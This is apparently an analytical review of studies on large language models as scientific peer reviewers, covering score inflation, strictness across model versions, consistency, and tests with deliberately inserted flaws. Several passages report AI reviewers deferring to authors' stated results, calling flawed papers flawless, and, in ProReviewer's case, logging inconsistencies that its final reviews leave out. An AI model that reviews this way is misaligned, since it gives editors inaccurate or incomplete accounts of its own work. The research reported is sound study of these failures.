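No expert scored the other 174 papers, which were the main reason GPT-5's average was as low as 2.30. If GPT-5 was giving very low scores to good papers, this comparison would miss most of them, because such a paper reached an expert only if the other two models scored it high enough to compensate. The low average may also have been fair. An automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions, and the conference accepted only 48 papers.

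Gemini almost certainly scored the papers higher than the experts did. If it scored all 79 papers at least as high as the expert did, the experts' average can't have been above about 3.3, while the three models together gave each paper 4.0 or more. Part of that gap is due to the selection effect again, this time working against the models, because the papers were picked for their high model scores. But that should affect all three models, so it probably can't explain why Gemini's difference from the experts was three times GPT-5's.

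One of Gemini's reviews called a submission "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human expert noticed that the analysis did not fully cover the paper's three datasets, and suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that "only the positive results were cherry-picked for presentation". Gemini praised the rigor of the same evaluation that the expert found incomplete, which looks like deference to stated results.

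Gemini was more critical of another submission, in which all three models flagged mismatches between the abstract and the results, including a conflict over which of two genes best predicted patients' outcomes. In a third submission, an LLM reviewer flagged a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Bianchi and colleagues present these cases as examples, which show that the models can find such errors but not how often they do.

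### Lower scores than people gave

In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, a December 2025 workshop paper by Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, most of the models gave scores below the human average for the full set of papers. Agents4Science has no such average. The study used 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, with 25 accepted and 25 rejected papers from each conference in each year from 2021 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored each paper from 1 to 10.

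| | ICLR average (spread) | NeurIPS average (spread) | Accepted paper outscores rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 5.70 (1.33) | 5.42 (0.97) | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.53 (0.83) | 5.50 (0.83) | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.38 (0.87) | 4.87 (1.17) | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 (1.11) | 4.88 (1.01) | 59% |

The spreads are standard deviations. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half, so a reviewer who scored at random would get 50%. It was calculated from the study's test statistics and averaged over the eight conference-years.

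The two Gemini models scored ICLR papers 1.2 to 1.3 points below the human average and NeurIPS papers about 0.5 points below it. GPT-4o mini's scores were close to the human average at both conferences. Bonifazi and colleagues conclude that human scores are higher and more widely spread, but the wider spread is clear only for ICLR. At NeurIPS, both Gemini models' scores were slightly more spread out than the human averages.

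Being strict didn't make the models discerning. In 15 of 24 comparisons, a model's scores for accepted and rejected papers did not differ significantly, although each comparison had only 50 papers. GPT-4o mini, whose averages look the most human, was the worst at telling the two groups apart. (The human figure of 87% is flattering, because the chairs used those same scores to make the decisions.)

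The choice of papers explains little of the models' low scores. Half of the sampled papers were accepted, a much larger share than the conferences accept, which raises the human average. If accepted and rejected papers differed in score by about as much as in the ICLR 2026 sample, the extra accepted papers would add about 0.3 points to the human average and about 0.2 to that of a fair second committee, so they would explain only about 0.1 points of the shortfall. The human scores were also recorded after the rebuttal, which raised the ICLR average by about 0.3 points in 2024. The models read the matching version of each paper but not the authors' replies. Together, these effects might account for 0.4 points, which is most of the shortfall at NeurIPS but only about a third of the one at ICLR.

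The prompt is a more likely explanation for the rest. Its instructions were to act as a rigorous reviewer for a top conference, apply the conference's acceptance rate, and reject outright any paper that was unsound, badly presented or short on original contribution. An effect of this size is plausible, since changing only the prompt moved GPT-5-mini's average by about a point and a half in the study by Zhu and colleagues. The model family is a less likely explanation, because three Gemini Flash models in the study by Li and colleagues were lenient in every research field at ICLR 2023 with a more neutral prompt, though they may not have been the same versions. The prompt can't explain everything, however, because GPT-4o mini's scores were close to the human average under the same strict prompt.

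### Strict verdicts from generous scores

*The AI Scientist*, an older study, shows that a model's recommendation can be much stricter than its score. In 2024, Lu and colleagues tested several versions of the study's reviewer on 500 ICLR 2022 papers. Each version gave an overall score and a separate recommendation to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues first took the recommendation as the decision, then ignored it and accepted every paper whose score reached a fixed threshold.

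| | Recommendation: rejected papers it accepts | Recommendation: accepted papers it rejects | Threshold | With threshold: rejected papers it accepts | With threshold: accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 0% | 8 | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 94% | 6 | 22% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 67% | 6 | 38% | 36% |
| GPT-4o with an example review | 4% | 76% | 6 | 31% | 39% |

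Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly every paper, while GPT-4o mini rejected nearly every one. After the thresholds replaced their recommendations, the two made almost the same mix of errors. Much of the difference between them therefore came from the cutoff each used for acceptance.

GPT-4o with an example review recommended accepting about 12% of the papers, but gave about 43% of them a 6 or more, which the form labels a weak accept. These percentages follow from the error rates and the share of papers that were accepted, 41%. GPT-4o therefore recommended rejecting roughly three in ten of all the papers despite giving them a 6 or more. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored papers generously and then rejected most of them when it acted as area chair.

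With the threshold, this version averaged 65% accuracy across accepted and rejected papers. Lu and colleagues called this near-human because people scored 66%. But the human figure came from an experiment at a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, and the ICLR 2022 decisions had been public long enough that they could have been in GPT-4o's training data.

They also reported that GPT-4o's score correlated at 0.18 with the average of the human reviewers' scores, while two individual human reviewers correlated at 0.14 with each other. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average is less noisy than a single review and so easier to predict. If two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, slightly better than GPT-4o did.

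In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found the system's reviewer too strict. They ran the system with GPT-4o and gave its reviewer ten human-written papers from OpenReview, five accepted and five rejected. It rejected nine, including at least four of the five that people had accepted.

Ten papers is a very small sample, and the result is consistent with the error rates in the developers' own table. At the rates for GPT-4o with an example review, the system should accept between one and two of ten such papers. Beel and colleagues report the system's recommendations but not its overall scores, so their test doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-4o's scores are high.

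They also had the reviewer judge seven papers that the AI Scientist had written. It rejected all seven, with some fair criticisms, such as the use of a single small dataset. But it didn't mention that four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, or that some had missing sections or repeated text. It reached the right verdicts while missing the most serious reasons for them, so a strict reviewer can defer to stated results as much as a lenient one does.

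### Newer models from the same companies

Some models in more recent comparisons give scores close to human ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave ICLR's reviewing guide and 300 ICLR 2026 submissions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ICLR rejected a third of these papers, accepted a third as posters and accepted a third as oral presentations, the highest category.

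| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude scored orals significantly lower than people did, but their scores for rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from people's. Gemini scored all three groups higher than people did, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, a score the other two models gave to none of them.

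The apparent strictness on orals probably comes from the same selection effect. With an overall ICLR average of about 4.3 and the usual correlation of 0.575 between committees, a fair second committee would give papers with a human average of 6.5 only about 5.6, so a median of 6 isn't strict. However, none of the models scored orals significantly higher than posters, while human reviewers did.

All three did score accepted papers higher than rejected ones. (The test statistics fit a sample of about 150 papers, not 300, so the results may rest on half the data. On that reading, an accepted paper outscored a rejected one 79% of the time for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude, 69% for Gemini and 92% for the human reviewers, whose scores again fed into the decisions.)

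Claude Opus 4.6 looks far more lenient in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, a November 2026 preprint. Guo (2026) had twenty models review 24 ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference made its decisions. The ratings ran from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 favored acceptance. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 82% of the papers it reviewed, while 31% of the human reviews gave one of those ratings.

Differences between the papers reviewed may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In Guo's study, Opus 4.6 gave an accept-side rating to only 28% of the decided ICLR 2026 papers that it did not claim to recognise. Every model that reviewed both sets placed the 2027 papers 9 to 20 percentile points higher than the 2026 papers. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to any paper that it placed above roughly the 42nd percentile, and with a threshold that low, even a modest shift moved many papers above it.

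Later versions of Claude Opus were much stricter on the 2027 papers. The share accepted fell from 82% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 46% for Opus 4.7, then was 54%, 17% and 12% for the next three versions, ending with Opus 5.5, released in September. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 79%, while two of the three Gemini 4 models accepted 8%. OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29%. The drop across Opus versions also appeared beyond these 24 papers. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%, and no paper fared better under Opus 5.5. Neither a reminder that most submissions fail nor an explicit acceptance rate in the prompt closed the gap.

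To find where the strictness came from, Guo removed the scores from each version's reviews and asked models to rate the remaining text. Averaged over the two versions as raters, the accept share was 35 points lower for Opus 5.5's criticisms than for Opus 4.6's. The gap was still 24 points after the reviews were rewritten in neutral wording. The rewritten reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, so the newer version was harsher partly because it raised more objections. Most of these objections seem to have been real. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, checked them against the text of 30 papers and judged 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's to be supported, though no human repeated the check.

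The strictest ratings carried little information. GPT-6.1 Sol and OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2, and gave a 1 or 2 to most of the award-winning papers they did not recognise (16 and 18 of 20, respectively). On 40 decided ICLR 2026 papers, the two models' ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance.

However, the same models ranked papers better when Guo asked them, after each review, for the paper's percentile among all submissions. GPT-6.1 Sol then ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 66% of the time, and Astra did so 72% of the time. On 119 of the 2027 submissions, the models' percentiles had a correlation of about 0.31 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.14 for a third human reviewer. This difference is not quite statistically significant. Still, the models seem to have judged the papers considerably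 better than their ratings suggested, because the ratings were almost all the same.

Another November preprint, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), found an even wider range on 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. It mainly studies how AI reviewers respond to authors' statements about their use of AI. In the baseline condition, where the statement said the authors had used no AI, ratings on a 0 to 10 scale averaged 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 4.29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 6.60 for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.08 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, had the highest average, 8.43. The study has no human scores for these papers, so it can't show which averages were too high or too low.

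Gemini 4 Argon put 80% of the papers on the accept side in this study and 33% in Guo's. The two studies used different papers, and nearly everything about their set-ups differed too. Leysen and colleagues asked only for a rating, with almost no reasoning beforehand. Guo used a high reasoning setting, asked for a full written review and told the models not to inflate scores. Guo also tested four models without that last instruction, and their accept shares rose by 8 to 21 points. A change of that size would not by itself explain Argon's 47-point difference.

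### Repeating a score

A single verdict would be partly luck if a model's scores changed from one run to the next. In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models score 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol was the steadiest model, giving the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

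Giving the same score ten times in a row is a demanding test, though Voss presents the inconsistency as a basic failure. If every paper were equally stable, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass for only about 54% of papers. For every model, the scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of the papers. Leysen and colleagues found that when a model rated the same paper twice, the ratings differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review first.

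The Auckland test measures only whether a model's scores are stable, not how high or meaningful they are, so a model that gave every paper a 6 would pass it perfectly. Guo compared the level of the scores with human reviews on 24 papers. GPT-6 Sol put 29% of the papers on the accept side, close to the 31% of human reviews, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, put only 4% there.

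## A test of whether broken reasoning changes the review

A reviewer can give sensible and repeatable scores without checking any claims, so comparing scores can't settle whether LLM reviewers defer to stated results. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested this more directly. They damaged the reasoning in published papers, gave the original and damaged versions to LLM reviewers, and compared the reviews. Dycke and Gurevych could not distinguish the effect of the damage from that of harmless changes such as British spelling.

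### What makes a paper sound

Dycke and Gurevych describe a paper's reasoning as a chain with four levels. The method is what the researchers did, and the results are what they measured. The conclusions are what they infer from the results, and the findings sum up the conclusions as a contribution to the field. Soundness passes up the chain:

- A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.
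- A conclusion is sound if all the results behind it are sound and together support it.
- A finding is sound if all the conclusions behind it are sound and together support it.
- A paper is sound only if all its findings are sound.

The model also assumes that each conclusion rests on the smallest set of results that could support it, and each finding on the smallest set of conclusions. Under this assumption, one broken link in the reasoning makes the whole paper unsound.

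Dycke and Gurevych damaged only the two upper links, from results to conclusions and from conclusions to findings. A reader can check these mostly from the paper itself, whereas judging whether a method could have produced a result takes knowledge of the field. A reviewer therefore could not fail the test merely for lack of background knowledge. However, the experiment can't show whether LLM reviewers recognise a badly designed method, which may be the more serious problem in practice.

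### Damaging edits and harmless edits

They made three kinds of damaging edit, one for each of the upper levels.

| Level | What the edit does | Original | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claims more than the conclusions support | A speech model outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech models | It "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Adds an outcome that no experiment produced | A training method raises accuracy on a set of maths problems by 5% | It also achieves "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
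| Result | Weakens or reverses a result that a conclusion needs | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907 | The score is 0.807 |

Other edits to findings turned a correlation into a cause, swapped cause and effect, or removed a condition from a claim.

GPT-4o-mini did most of this work. It extracted the chain of reasoning from each paper, broke a step supporting the most important finding, and rewrote the affected passages so the text still read smoothly. About 86% of the edits were in the running text, and the rest were in tables and figure captions. The figures were unchanged, but the LLM reviewers saw only text.

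The three examples differ in how serious they are. A careful reader should question a 7% improvement that appears in no table. "Outperforms all existing models" is an ordinary exaggeration, and a reviewer might well let it pass. The lower consistency score matters only if one of the paper's conclusions depends on the higher one.

An LLM's output can change after almost any change to its input, so a different review would not by itself show that the reviewer had noticed the broken reasoning. As a control, Dycke and Gurevych also edited the same papers in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or changed the layout by adding white space and moving tables and captions to the end. One of the two researchers inspected ten papers for each kind of edit and found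 the meaning unchanged in all of them.

The final set had 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions of 133 papers. Four harmless versions of each paper would make 532, so one of these counts is slightly off. All the papers had been accepted at machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025, which makes it more likely that their original reasoning was sound.

### Comparing the reviews

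Twelve LLM reviewers assessed every version. Nine were general models with a prompt. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-14B and Phi-4 each ran once with a general prompt and once with the conference's own reviewing guidelines, and GPT-4.1 ran only with the general prompt. TreeReviewer, which splits the task into a tree of questions, used GPT-4o-mini. The last two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, were smaller models that their developers had trained on peer reviews.

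For each edited version, Dycke and Gurevych measured how the review differed from the review of the original paper on three outcomes:

- the number of aspects related to soundness that the review discussed, which should rise if the reviewer notices the damage;
- the share of positive statements, which should fall;
- the overall score, which should also fall.

To compare the reviewers, they used an effect measure called z. For each outcome,

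z = |average change after damaging edits − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits

Suppose harmless edits change a reviewer's score by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and damaging edits lower it by 0.1 points on average. Then z is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A reviewer's final z is the average of its z values for the three outcomes.

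Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial reviewer, the oracle, to check that the procedure could detect a real reaction. The oracle took GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper and paraphrased it for every edited version. For damaged versions, it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score by a random amount.

### No reviewer reacted significantly

The table gives z for each reviewer and the uncorrected p-value for each outcome. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if damaging and harmless edits had the same average effect.

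| Reviewer | z | p, soundness comments | p, positive statements | p, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.702 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.126 | 0.641 | 0.488 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, general prompt | 0.078 | 0.242 | 0.163 | 0.058 |
| Phi-4, general prompt | 0.072 | 0.503 | 0.035 | 0.505 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.654 | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek-14B, general prompt | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.011 | 0.463 |
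| GPT-4o-mini, guidelines | 0.053 | 0.503 | 0.161 | 0.431 |
| DeepSeek-14B, guidelines | 0.051 | 0.466 | 0.488 | 0.208 |
| DeepSeek-V3, guidelines | 0.044 | 0.513 | 0.116 | 0.805 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.042 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.162 |
| TreeReviewer | 0.040 | 0.687 | 0.121 | 0.772 |
| Phi-4, guidelines | 0.029 | 0.617 | 0.786 | 0.515 |
| DeepSeek-V3, general prompt | 0.018 | 0.813 | 0.936 | 0.604 |

Excluding the oracle, two of the 36 p-values are below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. None is significant after correction for multiple tests.

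The z values also look like chance. Because z ignores the direction of a difference, random variation across this many versions would produce a z of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 even for a reviewer that never notices anything. The average over the 12 reviewers is 0.057, so their order means little. Reviewer2 has the highest z, 0.126, but its p-values are unremarkable, and it runs on Llama 2, the oldest model in the test. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that reviewing guidelines may distract a model, since the general prompt usually did better. It did better for three of the four models that ran with both prompts, but the differences are too small to support an explanation.

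The reviewers as a group may have reacted slightly. Six of the twelve p-values for positive statements are below 0.17, where chance would produce about two. This is weak evidence, because the cutoff favors finding an effect, the results may not be independent since the reviewers all read the same papers, and p-values don't show whether the reviews became more or less positive. But Dycke and Gurevych tested each reviewer separately, which could easily miss a small effect common to all of them.

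### Harmless edits changed the reviews a lot

On average, the harmless edits barely changed the three outcomes, as they should, but individual reviews changed considerably. For a sample of 48 papers, Dycke and Gurevych counted the statements that appeared in both the original review and the review of a harmless version, and divided by the number that appeared in either. This overlap ranged from 0.27 for DeepReviewer to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini with the general prompt. If two reviews have equally many statements, these overlaps mean that about 57% and 27% of the statements in each, respectively, have no match in the other.

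Dycke and Gurevych conclude that LLM reviewers are highly sensitive to the surface of a text, and recommend that every evaluation average over several harmless versions of each paper. The recommendation is sound, but the edits may not have caused all of the change in the reviews. Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer ran with settings that make their output partly random, and Leysen and colleagues found that an identical paper can get a different rating on a second run. The experiment would have needed two reviews of the same unchanged paper to separate this ordinary variation from a reaction to spelling or layout. The automatic matching of statements was also only 78% accurate when people checked it.

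Whatever its cause, the variation makes the main result harder to interpret, because a small reaction to the damage could disappear in it.

### How large a reaction the test could have missed

A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. Dycke and Gurevych address this with the oracle, whose reaction they describe as mild but notable. The procedure detected that reaction easily on all three outcomes, which shows that the procedure works. With 931 edited versions, it would usually have detected a z of about 0.2 on a single outcome, at least before the correction for multiple tests. So the reviewers' average reactions were either small or absent.

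The gap between 1.702 and 0.126 exaggerates the difference, though. The oracle only paraphrased an existing review, so harmless edits hardly changed what it wrote. Its overlap was 0.96, against at most 0.57 for the real reviewers. Because z divides by the variation under harmless edits, the same reaction produces a much larger z for the oracle than for a real reviewer.

Suppose a real reviewer varied three times as much as the oracle. If it reacted to every flaw as the oracle did, its z would be about 0.57, and the experiment would have found the effect. If it reacted to only one flaw in four, its z would be about 0.14, which the experiment could easily have missed. The factor of three is invented, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The experiment is good evidence that LLM reviewers don't usually react to broken reasoning, but weak evidence that they never do.

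### Noticing a flaw without changing the verdict

The paper's title says that automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning, but Dycke and Gurevych measured whether the reviews changed on average, not whether they mentioned the flaw. A reviewer that always lists about ten weaknesses might include the flaw and drop another criticism of the experiments, and none of the three outcomes would show it. One exaggerated sentence might also deserve little weight compared with a lack of novelty.

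Dycke and Gurevych argue that reviews weigh many factors and can't mention every concern, so they measured average effects instead of checking for particular comments. Across hundreds of papers, broken reasoning should still make reviews somewhat more critical. This argument is reasonable for the share of positive statements and the count of soundness comments. It is less convincing for the score, because many LLM reviewers give nearly every paper one of the same few scores, and one flaw may not be enough to lower a paper's score to the next option on the form.

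The average could also hide deference to stated results. Damaged findings and conclusions make a paper sound better than it is, while damaged results usually make it sound worse. A reviewer who believed every claim might score the exaggerated papers higher and the weakened ones lower, and the two effects would partly cancel out. A reviewer who checked the claims should be more critical of all three kinds of damaged paper. Dycke and Gurevych report the three kinds together, so their averages can't show whether this happened. Separate averages, with the direction of each change, would be a better test of deference.

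### Whether the edits really did harm

The test also depends on the damage being real. Three postgraduate researchers in language processing checked 92 damaged versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits compromised the paper's soundness. But they agreed poorly on the 25 versions used to measure agreement, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they answered yes or no, two of them gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. If all three judged all 25 versions, one dissented on about 15.

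The 90.2% figure therefore probably overstates how clearly harmful the edits were, because a majority vote counts a two-to-one split as a yes. The annotators' comments point to borderline cases, such as an edit that inserted the word "significant" as if someone had run a statistical test. Other LLM-inserted errors have similar problems. An audit of 40 in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that 33 were valid, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous.

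Dycke and Gurevych reply that comparing many damaged and harmless versions allows for some noise in the edits. If 30% of the edits did no harm, the average effect would shrink by 30%, which could hide a weak reaction but not a strong one. A bigger problem is that the annotators judged whether each edit harmed soundness, but not how much. If most of the damage was minor, a good reviewer might notice it and reasonably leave the score unchanged.

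Dycke and Gurevych also concede that the errors they introduced probably differ from those researchers make, but argue that a reviewer unaffected by these errors will fail on real papers too. That claim goes further than the evidence, because real reasoning errors can run through a whole paper, and a reviewer that overlooks one altered number might still object to a central comparison that makes no sense.

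The experiment has no human reviewers, so it can't show that people would have done better, and they might not have. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. One of Dycke and Gurevych's recommendations is that people and LLMs write reviews together and make up for each other's weaknesses. If people are supposed to check the paper's logic in that arrangement, someone needs to show that they do it reliably.

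### Why other studies report detection near 40%

Other research suggested that LLM reviewers were much better at finding errors. According to Dycke and Gurevych, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) reported that GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors in their test. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference to the kind of error. A model can spot a mistake in the formula for softmax, a standard function in machine learning, by recalling the correct version. But it has to compare parts of a paper that it has never seen analysed to see that a conclusion goes beyond the results.

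This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because all of their damaging edits were meant to require reasoning. A direct test would put errors of both kinds into the same papers and give them to the same reviewers.

The two studies also measured different things. Zhang and Abernethy used retracted papers with known problems and had an LLM judge whether a review identified those problems. A reviewer could do well on that test and still show no average change in the number of soundness comments, the tone or the score. The 40% and the null result could therefore both be correct even if the kind of error made no difference.

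### A partial repeat with a newer model

The most obvious limitation today is the age of the models. Dycke and Gurevych ran the reviews between May and July 2025, and the strongest models they used were GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Much stronger models were available by the time their paper appeared in a journal in 2026. Dycke and Gurevych have released the edited papers so that others can test their own reviewers, but no one seems to have published a full repeat with the 2026 flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

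*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), from the same laboratory, partly repeats the experiment. It used 115 of the papers, each with all three kinds of damage, and counted how often a review listed the inserted flaw among the paper's weaknesses. Three of the seven reviewers ran on Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model newer than any in the original experiment. The other four ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model with extra training for reviewing.

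| Reviewer | Model | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
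| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

All the reviewers missed most of the flaws, but several found far too many for "fail to detect" to be a full description. Detection rates of 15% to 27% are low enough that the original experiment might not have picked them up. Nobody measured detection rates for the older models, so the repeat doesn't show that the newer model was better.

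The percentages are approximate because GPT-5.4 nano decided whether each review had identified the flaw. When people checked 50 of its decisions, 88% of the detections it reported were correct. Fang and colleagues describe no comparison with reviews of the original or harmless versions, so a reviewer that accuses every paper of exaggerating would get some hits without noticing the flaw. They also don't report whether finding a flaw lowered the score, so the repeat leaves the original experiment's question open.

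Dycke and Gurevych also left open whether LLM reviewers overlook the relevant passages or read them and fail to see the problem. ProReviewer's logs help with this question. It reads a paper section by section and marks claims in its log as supported, weak or invalid. Fang and colleagues examined the logs and reviews for 150 flaws that ProReviewer had missed, 50 of each of three kinds.

About half of the misses on damaged results happened because ProReviewer did not recheck the altered number against the table or figure. In one example, an altered table entry meant that the paper's method no longer beat a baseline, but ProReviewer deferred to the text's claim of an improvement and recorded it as supported.

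ProReviewer's reviews missed 73% of the damaged conclusions, but in 44% of those cases its log had recorded the inconsistency. It therefore logged but did not report about 32% of all damaged conclusions, more than the 27% it did report. In one case, the log marked a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, while the review mentioned only missing baselines and limited ablations (tests that remove parts of a method). The objection that a reviewer may notice a flaw and give it no weight thus applies to at least this system.

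Damaged findings were hardest to catch when the edit reversed cause and effect. These reversals made up 12 of the 50 missed findings, and ProReviewer's reviews touched on only 3 of the 12, and only vaguely. Both directions can sound plausible, so a reviewer has to work out which one the experiment could support.

Two other 2026 studies also point to weak checking, although neither repeats this experiment. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that existing review systems did relatively poorly at finding inserted contradictions. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a task in which AI agents reviewed a manuscript and its data. Every experimental result ended in the same digit, a likely sign of fabrication, but the vast majority of the agents missed this and criticised relatively minor reproducibility problems instead.

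## A test of whether reviewers notice contradictions put into a paper

A plain contradiction is easier to spot than broken reasoning. If an abstract reports a 2.5× speed-up and the results section reports 2.25×, a reviewer who knows nothing about the field can object just by comparing the two passages. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) put 145 errors, most of them contradictions like this, into 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and counted how many the reviews pointed out. The reviewers were two open-weight models that read both text and images, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Mistral's Pixtral-Large. They found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary reviewing prompt.

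### The papers and their scores

The audit covered 165 submissions. Of these, 150 were divided by their human scores into 50 clear rejects, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear accepts. The other 15 were accepted papers whose original versions Alharbi recovered from the Internet Archive. Both models reviewed every paper with and without its figures, three times each, and gave scores from 1 to 10.

Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. Given only the text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. They scored the clear rejects at least 3.6 points higher than the human reviewers did, but the clear accepts only slightly higher.

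The selection effect explains some of this, since Alharbi sorted the papers by the same human scores. But a second committee as noisy as those at NeurIPS 2021 would still score the clear accepts about 2 points higher than the clear rejects. The models' scores for the two groups differed by at most 0.2 points, even though the models read most of the accepted papers in their revised versions.

Adding the figures raised Pixtral's scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points and Qwen's by 0.5 to 0.9. Qwen's average score was highest, at 8.1, for the recovered papers, which people had given only 5.6.

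Qwen also acted as an editor, with the paper and a pair of reviews in front of it. Its decisions matched ICLR's for 60.6% of the pairs, exactly the same as a rule that accepts every paper with an average score of 6 or more. When the averages are all above 7, that rule accepts nearly everything. (60.6% is 100 out of 165, which is what an editor would get by accepting every paper if ICLR had accepted 100 of them.)

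Alharbi also added the names of prestigious institutions, or obscure invented ones, to the papers. This changed the average scores by no more than 0.05 points and had no significant effect on error detection. The detection result is more informative, because scores that vary so little are unlikely to reveal a bias.

### The inserted errors

The errors fell into three categories: wrong numbers and overstated claims, reversed logic or trends, and descriptions that don't match a figure.

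| Category | Original | Changed to | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and claims | A 2.25× speed-up | A 2.5× speed-up | The results still report 2.25× |
| Numbers and claims | The method is significantly better than the baseline | The same claim, with "p = 0.08" added | The usual cutoff for significance is 0.05 |
| Logic and trends | The training and test data don't overlap | The model trains and tests on the same data | The set-up section describes separate data |
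| Logic and trends | Accuracy improves with depth | Accuracy degrades with depth | The tables show an improvement |
| Figures | The distribution in a figure is symmetric | It is strongly skewed to the right | Only the figure itself |

Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, and an automated check screened them after insertion. As the main safeguard, each edit left the contradicting evidence in the paper so that a careful reader could find it. For nine of the errors, that evidence was only in a figure. Alharbi adds that a further review made sure reviewers could detect the errors, but doesn't say who did this or how many errors they rejected.

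The errors also differ a lot in importance. Training and testing on the same data would invalidate a paper's results, while a speed-up of 2.5× instead of 2.25× might be a typo that a reviewer notices but doesn't mention.

A review got credit for an error only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong. Pixtral-Large made these judgements too. Alharbi rechecked 63 of them and agreed with 58.

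### What the models found

| | Ordinary prompt, text only | Ordinary prompt, with figures | Cross-checking prompt, text only | Cross-checking prompt, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11% | 6% | 22% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large | 18% | 14% | 25% | 25% |

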